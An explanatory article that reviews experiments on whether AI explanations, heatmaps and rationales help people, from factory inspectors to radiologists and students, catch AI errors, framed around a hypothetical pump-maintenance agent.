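*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a test that an engineer could also run. The researchers ask the model for an edit to the input that would change its answer, then make the edit and check whether the answer changes. For example, the pump agent's explanation might be that it would have recommended an inspection if vibration had been level for the last three days. The engineer could flatten those three days in a copy of the data and run the agent again. The edit should be small,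 because deleting the entire vibration record would probably change the recommendation too, without revealing much about the reason for it.

### Does the explanation stay the same when nothing important changes?

The agent's reason for suspecting the bearing should stay the same if the roster lists a different fitter for Thursday. *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, from the personnel and finance software company Workday, reports that four language models tested for this kind of stability averaged only 0.51 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. The models substantially rewrote their explanations even after trivial changes to the data.

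This figure comes from an experiment on online shopping. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) invented customers with histories of 10 to 50 purchases and clicks, and asked each model to explain why a shop had recommended a particular item. They then altered the history, for instance by adding random clicks, shuffling the order or deleting ratings, and asked about the same item again, which gave them 500 pairs of explanations per model. Paired explanations were most alike in length (about 0.71) and least alike in phrasing (0.38). The largest model scored 0.53 overall and the two smallest 0.49.

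It's hard to conclude much from these scores about whether the reasons changed. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity of meaning by counting shared words, so an explanation scores lower if it expresses the same meaning in different words. They give no score for running an unaltered history twice, and language models often reword an answer the second time. The scores also hardly varied with the severity of the alteration, averaging 0.533 for the mildest and 0.524 for the most severe, as we would expect if most of the difference were ordinary rewording. Some of the alterations were also substantial, with the most severe replacing up to half of a customer's history.

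A more basic limitation is that the models hadn't chosen the items. The researchers told each model what the shop had recommended and asked it to justify the choice, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation matches the reason for a decision. Workday also says it didn't test any of the workplace examples in its article.

The method would still be useful at the plant with one addition. The company could first run the agent several times on identical data to measure how much its rationales vary, and then change the fitter's name. If the rationales vary more than before, or start to cite different evidence, the name is affecting them when it shouldn't. The company should also try a change that ought to matter, such as removing the last week of the trend, because an agent that always gives the same rationale would pass the first test.

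Heatmaps can differ even when the data and the classifier stay the same, because there are several ways to calculate them. Suppose a fault classifier scores a vibration chart by its strongest patch, and the chart has one patch worth 10 and another worth 8. One method blanks out each patch in turn and records how far the score falls. Without the first patch the score drops from 10 to 8, and without the second it stays at 10, so the heatmap marks only the first. Another method, Shapley values, adds the patches in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. That gives 6 to the first patch and 4 to the second, so this heatmap marks both. Both calculations are correct, so an engineer who wants to know whether the second patch mattered would need to know which method produced the heatmap.

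### Five ways to test the engineer

Suppose the explanation is faithful, and the agent recommends replacing a bearing whenever vibration at that bearing has climbed for a week, whatever the other data show. The tests below, ordered from weakest to strongest, check whether the engineer understands this.

| Test | Question about the pump |
|---|---|
| Rating her own understanding | How well do you understand why the agent recommended a new bearing, from 1 to 7? |
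| Predicting the output | Here are ten days of data from another pump. What will the agent recommend? |
| Predicting the output after a change | Suppose a second sensor on the same bearing had shown no rise. What would the agent have recommended? |
| Naming the faulty step | Here is the agent's record of steps. Which step, if any, went wrong? |
| Foreseeing failure | Which of next month's pumps will the agent get wrong? |

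An engineer's rating of an explanation is easy to collect, but it measures how she feels about the explanation. She could give a high rating to a clear sentence about bearing wear even if it didn't reflect the agent's actual reasons or she couldn't act on it.

An engineer asked to predict the agent's recommendation can be wrong, but she can also do well without knowing anything about the agent. If it recommends a new bearing for nine out of ten of the pumps it flags, she'll score 90% by always answering "new bearing". She could also diagnose each pump herself and assume that the agent will agree, which works as long as the agent is usually right. The test therefore needs a comparison group of engineers who make the same predictions without seeing any explanations.

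The question about a second sensor is harder to answer from knowledge of pumps alone. A worn bearing would probably shake both sensors, so if only one reading rose, a good engineer would suspect that sensor. If she assumes that the agent reasons as she does, she'll predict that it would recommend an inspection. But this agent ignores the second sensor and would still recommend a new bearing. She can predict that only if she knows how its reasoning differs from hers. The most informative changes are therefore those where the agent's rule and good engineering lead to different answers.

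To name the faulty step, she has to judge the agent's reasoning as well as follow it. The record might show that the agent pulled the vibration data, fitted a trend, compared it with earlier bearing failures and concluded that the bearing was worn. Each of these steps is fine, but the agent made the mistake of not checking the sensor mount. The test should also include some records with no mistake. Otherwise, she'd know there was a mistake to find, which she doesn't know in her ordinary work.

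To predict where the agent will fail, an engineer must know both the agent and the plant. She might pick the pumps whose sensors the painters removed last week, or those next to a new compressor that shakes the floor. If the agent will be wrong about ten pumps in 100, ten random picks would include one of them on average, so finding five would be well above chance. She may have learned to do this from months of watching the agent make mistakes rather than from its explanations, which is another reason to include a comparison group. Either way, she can use this knowledge to decide when to check a sensor.

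### More confidence, hardly better predictions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers the middle test in the table, predicting an answer after a change. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Afterwards, they made and rated their predictions again, this time with GPT-4's explanation to read.

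With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A company that relied on its reviewers' confidence ratings would have overestimated how much the explanations helped.

Even the two-point improvement may not be due to the explanations. The volunteers always saw them second, when they had already considered each question once and had more practice. The sample is also small, and trivia questions are very different from pump data. Still, the volunteers' written comments suggest how an explanation can help or mislead. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the altered question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them away from a correct first guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous.

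Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Seeing explanations improved the stronger of two models by about 15 percentage points and the weaker by about 30. On the questions that people also answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. This is a reason for caution about the gains Mayne and colleagues measured, since all of their predictors were models too. An explanation may contain useful information that a person reading it misses.

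### Predicting a model and missing its mistakes

An engineer who can predict what the agent will recommend seems likely to be better at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The work predates today's language models and used a much simpler system, a formula that estimated New York apartment prices.

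In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments, each described by eight facts such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some were given a formula that estimated the price from only two of these facts, and others were given one that used all eight. Half of each group could see how much each fact added to the price, while the other half could not see how the formula worked. A further group had no formula. The researchers made both formulas give the same rounded price for every apartment in the test, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the formula.

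After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the formula would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. A participant who noticed the error could correct it by giving a much lower estimate.

People who saw the workings of the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output, so they would have scored highest on a test of understanding. But they didn't follow its good predictions more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, and participants who could see a formula's workings were less likely to correct its large mistakes on the unusual apartments.

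In an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, people who saw all the workings of the eight-fact formula were the worst at predicting its output. Showing them the workings seems to have harmed both prediction and correction, so the evidence that these are separate abilities comes from the two-fact formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. Two of the later experiments support this. When participants estimated the price themselves before seeing the formula, those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen labeled an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. An engineer at the pump could likewise follow the agent's trend calculation step by step, predict its recommendation exactly, and never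 notice the line in the log about painters removing the sensor.

The participants had no special knowledge of the housing market, and an experienced engineer might spot an odd pump more readily than they spotted an odd apartment. They also saw a complete formula, whereas a written rationale gives far less detail and could distract less. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often explanations will make engineers worse at catching errors, but they do show that a company can't test only whether engineers can predict the agent's recommendations and assume that they will also catch its errors.

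### Explanations that people liked and that changed little

A study of hospital staff in Germany had a different kind of mixed result. For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a program that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when too many people are on the early shift. They tested it with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, in varying order.

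Unlike a language model's rationale, these explanations were faithful by design, because they came from the calculation that produced the suggestion. The program gave each shift plan a penalty for staffing gaps and broken rules, and looked for changes that would lower it. The brief explanation named the part of the penalty that fell most, for example "reduction of overstaffing", and left out the smaller effects.

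Participants made 49 comments about explanations in this part of the study, of which 32 were positive and four negative. Several people said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions out of six with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

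Eye-tracking glasses showed that the explanations changed where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that people used the explanations as reassurance instead of checking the plan themselves. That's plausible, but the suggestions also had more text under them, which takes time to read. Three participants didn't notice the explanations.

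With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on acceptance. It also can't show whether the explanations improved decisions, because the researchers didn't classify the suggestions as right or wrong. No one had to say why the program made a suggestion or predict its next one, so we don't know whether the staff who praised the explanations understood them.

The researchers tested understanding in another part of the study, where the program forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. A shaded band around each forecast line showed the uncertainty and was wider on less certain days. Participants were good at naming the days on which they had to change the plan, scoring 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrong ones. They scored 0.38 when naming the days with the lowest uncertainty in the care forecast, and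 0.31 when naming those with the highest uncertainty in the absence forecast. Many had looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest, and some still did so after reading a note that explained how to interpret it. Participants' confidence in their decisions was not significantly related to how well they had answered the questions about the forecasts.

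## Do explanations help industrial workers accept right advice and reject wrong advice?

Unlike the nurse-scheduling study, an experiment in a Siemens factory could show whether explanations improved decisions. Siemens knew which products were defective, so the researchers could count how often workers followed right advice and how often they overruled wrong advice.

### Inspecting circuit boards at Siemens

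*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial held in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. In the trial, 56 experienced factory workers inspected photographs of printed circuit boards. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, of which 28 were defective, for example because a component was missing or faced the wrong way.

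The screen showed the board, a picture of a faultless board of the same type, and a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the board. Both groups saw the same scores, so only the heatmap could explain a systematic difference between them.

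The AI had learned from another 200 photographs, all of faultless boards. It scored each new photograph by its similarity to these, and the heatmap coloured the places where the photograph differed. This method doesn't need a list of possible defects, but dust or a change in the light can also lower a good board's score. In the trial, the AI was wrong about five of the 200 boards, an agent error rate of 2.5%. It flagged three good boards and passed two defective ones.

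The researchers excluded eight workers, six of whom ran out of time. That left 22 workers without heatmaps and 26 with them.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that she rejected. It prevents a worker from scoring well just because most boards are good. Someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

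The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps were significantly better at following right advice and at overruling wrong advice. They took about as long per board as workers without them, but this comparison excludes six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had no heatmap. When Senoner and colleagues put all the excluded workers back in, the gain in balanced accuracy was 8.1 points.

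The catch rates (86.4% without heatmaps and 96.9% with them) are based on only five AI mistakes, and every worker judged the same five boards. The group without heatmaps failed to catch 15 errors out of 110, and the group with heatmaps failed to catch 4 out of 130. Five different mistakes could have produced a different result. Only two of the five were defects that the AI had missed, which is the more serious kind of mistake for a factory.

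### Where the gain came from

Most of the improvement came from boards that the AI had judged correctly. The false correction rate was 6.5% without heatmaps and 1.4% with them. Senoner and colleagues write that workers without heatmaps were "3.6 times more likely" to overrule right advice. That figure is the difference between the two rates, 5.1 percentage points, divided by 1.4. It is easy to misread as the ratio of the rates, which is 4.6.

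For an average worker without a heatmap, 6.5% comes to about 13 needless corrections. The factory would have misjudged five boards by simply following the AI's score, about 13 with a worker reviewing the score, and about three with a worker who also had a heatmap.

Some of the needless corrections let defective boards through. The average worker without a heatmap approved about five of the 28 defective boards, and the AI had correctly flagged at least four of those five. With no heatmap to show them where to look, these workers probably saw a low score, searched the board for a few seconds, found nothing and decided that the AI was wrong.

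This suggests that the heatmap helped workers without teaching them much about the AI. A worker can look at a bright spot, compare it with the same spot on the reference picture and see a missing component without knowing how the AI calculated the score. The trial didn't test whether workers understood the score, so we can't tell whether those with heatmaps understood it better.

The workers' opinions of the AI would have been a poor guide to how much the heatmaps helped. On a scale from 1 to 7, workers with heatmaps gave an average of 5.04 for whether the AI provided clear explanations, and workers who saw no explanation gave 4.59. Average ratings of whether they could trust the AI were closer, at 5.04 with heatmaps and 4.86 without.

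Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online who had no experience inspecting circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their catch rate from 65.8% to 79.1% and lowered their false correction rate from 7.1% to 4.8%, so heatmaps can help people without expertise. Expertise still mattered, since factory workers without heatmaps caught more of the AI's mistakes than online participants with them. A third online group worked without AI and had a balanced accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 81.4% for those who saw the score and 87.6% for those who also saw the heatmap. The factory trial had no such group, so it didn't measure how well Siemens workers inspect boards by eye alone.

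### The correction rate falls while review improves

A manager who saw only the correction rate could easily have misinterpreted the heatmap's effect. As an illustration, suppose that the AI is wrong about 5% of boards, twice its error rate in the trial, and that workers catch errors and overrule right advice as often as they did in Zug. The formula for the correction rate then gives

without heatmaps: c = 0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95 × 0.065 ≈ 10.5%

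with heatmaps: c = 0.05 × 0.969 + 0.95 × 0.014 ≈ 6.2%

The correction rate drops by about two fifths, but workers would let through about two errors per 1,000 boards instead of seven, so the drop doesn't mean that they have stopped checking. The rate falls because right recommendations are much more common than wrong ones. Catching more errors adds about half a percentage point to the rate, while making fewer needless corrections takes almost five points off it.

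The same happens at the trial's actual error rate of 2.5%, where the correction rate falls from about 8.5% to 3.8%.

### Radiologists followed the AI more, even when it was wrong

Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment in early 2024, with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each examined 50 chest X-rays online and decided whether at least one lung lesion was visible. Seven of the X-rays showed one. As in the factory, everyone saw a score from an AI and about half also saw a heatmap. This AI was less accurate than the factory's. It was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays, as it missed two lesions and flagged three X-rays that showed none.

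Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, and again made no significant difference to speed. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Without heatmaps, the average radiologist reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 X-rays that had none, and with heatmaps in about ten. Radiologists with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions, far more than the AI's 71.4%.

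Radiologists with heatmaps overruled right advice less often (17.9% of the time, compared with 27.6% without them), but they also overruled wrong advice less often (50.8% compared with 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues report a significance test only for the first difference. A simple comparison of the 565 judgements of wrong advice gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the second difference could be chance. That calculation treats the judgements as independent, but each radiologist made five of them and everyone saw the same X-rays. The radiologists showed no sign of the improvement in catching errors that appeared at Siemens.

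The table applies the same assumed agent error rate of 5% to both groups of professionals.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (h) | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| False correction rate (f) | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Correction rate (c) | 10.5% | 6.2% | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Errors that pass, per 1,000 | 7 | 2 | 21 | 25 |

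The correction rate falls substantially in both cases, but factory workers let through fewer errors and radiologists let through slightly more.

One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check a bright spot on the heatmap against a reference picture, since every faultless board of a given type looks the same. Healthy chests vary from patient to patient, as Senoner and colleagues note when they explain why they didn't repeat the X-ray task with lay people. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion, and the highlight may influence that judgement.

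The two tasks also used different kinds of heatmap. The circuit-board heatmaps marked where a photograph differed from photographs of good boards. The X-ray heatmaps marked the areas that had contributed most to the AI's prediction. This helps trace the prediction, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong in those areas.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a research review, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty were prominent in 53 studies and had both positive and negative effects.

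### What happens when the highlight is in the wrong place

At Siemens, the AI was sometimes wrong about a board, but the researchers didn't test what happens when the AI is right and the heatmap points to the wrong spot. The two can disagree because developers often calculate the heatmap separately from the recommendation. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested this kind of error with images of chocolate bars in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*.

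Their participants were mostly young adults from a university's participant pool, 30 in each of two experiments. On each trial, a message said whether the AI had judged the chocolate faulty or okay. The participant then saw a mould of 81 bars and had five seconds to decide whether one had a small defect. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had reported one. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes themselves, which let them control how often each kind of mistake occurred.

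The first experiment used six types of fault, some much easier to see than others. The second used only the hardest type, a fracture, on a mould with even lighting. The table shows how often participants made the wrong final decision.

| What the AI did | Exp. 1, no box | Exp. 1, boxes | Exp. 2, no box | Exp. 2, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault, with any box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
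| Reported a real fault, with any box elsewhere | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Reported a fault in a good mould | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Without boxes, the first two rows describe the same situation, in which the AI correctly reports a fault and the participant has to find it. A box on the fault made this much easier. In the second experiment, it almost eliminated errors and cut the average decision time from 3.2 to 1.2 seconds. When the box was elsewhere, participants were wrong more than half the time. The differences in the other three rows were not statistically significant.

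A misplaced box led people to reject right advice, because they looked inside it, saw good chocolate and concluded that the mould was fine. Anyone who ignored the chocolate and the box and simply agreed with the AI's message would have been right every time. A company's log would record these rejections as corrections, and a manager might take them as evidence that reviewers were checking carefully. That would be partly true, since the reviewers had checked the evidence they were given.

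Müller and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements to find out why they missed the faults. In the second experiment, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when boxes were misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there were no boxes. They looked directly at the fault in 53.6% of trials with misplaced boxes and 74.9% of trials without boxes. Many of the additional mistakes therefore seem to have happened because participants never looked at the fault, although some may have looked and failed to recognise it.

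Researchers call this narrowing of attention attentional tunnelling, and it long predates today's AI. Müller and colleagues describe earlier studies of mammography, luggage screening and military surveillance in which people missed a target because a marker drew their attention elsewhere. In one study of radiological images, complete circles around suspected tumours helped people find tumours inside the circles more than broken circles did, but made them more likely to miss tumours outside. Making a highlight more noticeable may therefore help people find what it marks but also cause them to miss more elsewhere.

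Searching less did no harm when the AI reported a fault in a good mould. Eye tracking showed that participants with boxes spent about half as long searching the rest of the mould (2.1 seconds instead of 3.9), and they made no more mistakes because there was no fault to miss. But a worker who sees an empty box can't know whether the mould is good or the fault is elsewhere.

People differed considerably in how long they kept searching, and only a few gave up almost immediately. Müller and colleagues think many participants may have judged the AI by the evidence it highlighted because checking everything else took too much effort, not because they were irrational. They compare this with a program that identifies a dog but highlights the grass. Nobody would conclude from the highlight that the picture showed no dog, since anyone can see one at a glance, but a tiny fracture in one of 81 bars takes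 much longer to find.

Across all trials, the boxes still reduced errors, from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. Under the definitions used for plant reviewers, the correction rate in the second experiment fell from about 34% to 21%, almost entirely because participants rejected right advice less often. The catch rate barely changed, from about 74% to 71%. So heatmaps and boxes lowered the correction rate in all three settings. The catch rate rose among factory workers, may have fallen among radiologists and stayed about the same in the chocolate task.

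### What the Siemens gain depends on

The boxes helped overall because most of them were in the right place. When the AI correctly reported a fault, the box was on it 82% of the time. In the second experiment, a well-placed box prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds and a misplaced one caused about 25. At those rates, boxes would reduce errors on these moulds as long as at least 45% were well placed. But people would probably behave differently if the boxes were more reliable. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on reliable markers and so made more mistakes when a marker was wrong. A box that is right 99% of the time could therefore cause more errors each time it is wrong, even if it causes fewer in total.

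The heatmaps at Siemens had an advantage here because the AI scored each board by comparing it with good ones, and the heatmap showed where a similar comparison found differences. A board with a missing component would therefore tend to have both a low score and a bright spot where the component should be. But the published accuracy figures cover only the score, so we don't know how often the brightest area was on the defect. A factory that uses a different kind of AI, with a heatmap calculated separately, should measure this before expecting the same benefit.

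The benefit also depends on whether workers can check the highlighted spot. At Siemens, the photograph usually contained the answer, and the reference picture showed what the spot should look like. For the pump with the loose sensor, a heatmap would correctly highlight the rise in vibration, but the engineer couldn't tell from the chart that the bolt had come loose.

Müller and colleagues suggest a related reason false alarms did little harm in the chocolate task. Every visible irregularity counted as a fault, so participants only had to see whether the box contained one. In earlier studies with more ambiguous images, people also had to decide what they were looking at, and false alarms from the AI led to more wrong decisions. A factory inspector judging whether a scratch is deep enough to reject a product has a harder task than one looking for missing components, and a highlight could make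 a harmless scratch look serious.

Conditions at work may also differ from those in the trial. Defects made up 14% of the boards, which Senoner and colleagues say is more than workers normally see. When defects are rarer, inspectors may search less, with or without a heatmap. The trial also lasted at most 35 minutes, so it can't show whether workers would stop looking beyond the bright spots after a few months. The chocolate experiments are even less like normal work. Two thirds of the moulds had a fault, the participants weren't trained inspectors, and the AI's advice and boxes contained more mistakes than most factories would tolerate. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how a misplaced highlight causes mistakes than of how many it would cause on a production line.

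### AI support in a control room

All three tasks involved still images, but control-room operators have to decide what to do while the plant keeps changing. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Managing the unexpected*, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. Every group dealt with the same three faults, two in a methanol tank's pressure system and one that could overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

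The groups received increasing amounts of help.

| Group | Filtered alarms | Procedures on screen | AI decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Groups 3 and 4 differed only in whether they had AI support, so comparing them isolates the effect of that support as a whole. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because no group received the AI's recommendations without them. Senoner and colleagues could isolate the heatmap's effect because both of their groups saw the same score.

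The experiment also shows that the choice of task can affect the result. Filtering out less important alarms did not significantly change the error rate for either tank fault. For the reactor fault, participants with filtered alarms were significantly less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). If the researchers had tested only the two easier tank faults, they might have concluded that filtering alarms doesn't prevent errors.

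## Why do explanations expose some errors and hide others?

Heatmaps helped factory workers at Siemens catch more of the AI's mistakes, but radiologists with heatmaps caught no more mistakes than radiologists without them. Researchers have proposed three main reasons for the difference.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only when it lets the person verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze lets anyone verify the solution by checking whether the line crosses a wall. The agent's rationale for the pump gives an engineer little help in verifying its recommendation, because a loose sensor produces the same rise in vibration as a worn bearing.

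In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people check an AI's recommendations when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. An explanation that could reveal every error would therefore make no difference if reading it took longer than doing the job by hand.

On the remaining account, an explanation reassures the engineer. The engineer sees a paragraph of reasoning under the recommendation, assumes the agent has good grounds, and orders the bearing without examining the reasoning.

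All three can be true at once, and a small calculation shows how they fit together. Suppose a share e of the agent's recommendations is wrong, a check has a chance d of revealing an error, catching an error saves L minutes, and the check takes k minutes. On average, the check is worth making if

e · d · L > k

Suppose the agent is wrong one time in ten, and an unnecessary bearing replacement takes four hours. Walking to the pump takes the engineer ten minutes and reveals an error nine times out of ten. The walk then avoids 0.1 × 0.9 × 240 = 21.6 minutes of unnecessary work on average, which is more than the ten minutes it takes, so she should go. A good explanation could make the check more likely to catch an error by directing her to something that distinguishes a loose sensor from a worn bearing. It could also make the check quicker by linking to the last inspection of the sensor mount.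 But a reassuring explanation could lower her estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If she thinks it is wrong only one time in 50, the walk seems to save only 4.3 minutes, and she stays at her desk.

If the agent really were wrong only one time in 50, she'd be right to stay. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which, as an AI system's errors become rarer, an employer has to pay people much more to keep them checking, and may prefer a less reliable system that keeps them engaged.

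People sometimes skip explanations for reasons other than the time needed to read them. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as lending officers. Many chose not to see why an AI had flagged a borrower as risky, although the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender played a part. They skipped explanations most often when their bonuses depended on loans being repaid. Reading the explanation would have taken little time, but it might have given them a reason not to follow profitable advice.

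### Logic questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of aid on two very different tasks. One was answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and the other was working out which abstract figure completes a grid. Each group had 20 science and engineering students. Each student answered ten questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

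Some groups saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a written rationale or the probability that the AI gave to each option.

| | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, human expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
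| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Puzzles, language model's rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

The middle column is stricter than a catch rate, since a student who rejected the AI's answer and picked another wrong one doesn't count.

On the logic questions, the language model's rationales helped students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The improvement on wrong answers is more surprising, because those rationales supported wrong answers. The verification account fits this result better than the idea that rationales only reassure, which would predict that students caught fewer of these mistakes. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to answer it, so she can check each step of the argument against the text and may notice where it fails. Even so, students with rationales missed more than half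 of the AI's mistakes.

The evidence for that improvement is fairly weak. The 20 students each judged four wrong answers, so 47.5% is 38 judgements out of 80, compared with 22 for students who saw only the answer. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.01 if we treat the judgements as independent. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in recovery across the four groups, but they give the same test statistic for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

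On the visual puzzles, students without AI got 24.6% right, and every form of AI support raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding more information to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Students who saw probabilities recovered from wrong answers most often and those who read rationales least often, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The rationales and the probabilities also came from different models, which probably made different mistakes.

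Rationales may have done so much better on logic questions because they were easier to check. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a reader has to translate words into shapes to check a rationale for a visual puzzle, whereas a logic question and its rationale are both text. The puzzle rationales may also have been worse, as the language model had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles and the researchers had to supply the counts. In the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, which could warn a student that it was unsure, but in the logic task it often gave a wrong answer a very high probability. Because the two experiments differed in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered most.

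A smaller experiment better supports the reassurance account. In it, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then dipped to 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, dipped from 3.66 to 3.61 with the answer, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate, much as Hong and Roth's volunteers gained confidence but hardly improved at prediction.

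### Explanations that most people skipped

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare explanation formats and found that many participants barely read the explanations. They analysed the choices of 283 people recruited online, who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's grades and background, made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Most participants also saw which facts had counted for or against the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

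The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to pick the wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with their own choice every time, so they had little reason to read further. Across the experiment, people took about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This fits the idea that people read an explanation when they expect it to be worth the effort, since an explanation of something they already believe has little to offer. If the engineer suspects the bearing before she opens a recommendation that also identifies it as the fault, she probably won't read the explanation, and nobody will question the diagnosis if it's wrong.

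When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. A useful explanation should widen this gap of 14 percentage points. The table splits the results by whether people had experience with AI.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all formats | 51.0% | 40.2% |
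| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, all formats | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience to switch about three quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. People with AI experience resisted the text better, but they switched only 14 points more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. With bar charts, they switched more often when the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues compare these subgroups only descriptively, and some of the percentages probably come from few cases, so the bar-chart result could easily be due to chance.

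People who saw text spent about four times as long on their second choice as people without an explanation, which suggests they didn't ignore it, though some of that time went to reading. The text seems to have persuaded them without helping them judge. Under the verification account, this may be because the text showed which facts had influenced the AI, but not whether those facts meant that the student would drop out. Participants' final choices were right in 72.3% of cases, up from 65.5% on their own and about the same as the AI alone.

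Explanations can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted words about gender, such as "he" or "she", instead of words about the job. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

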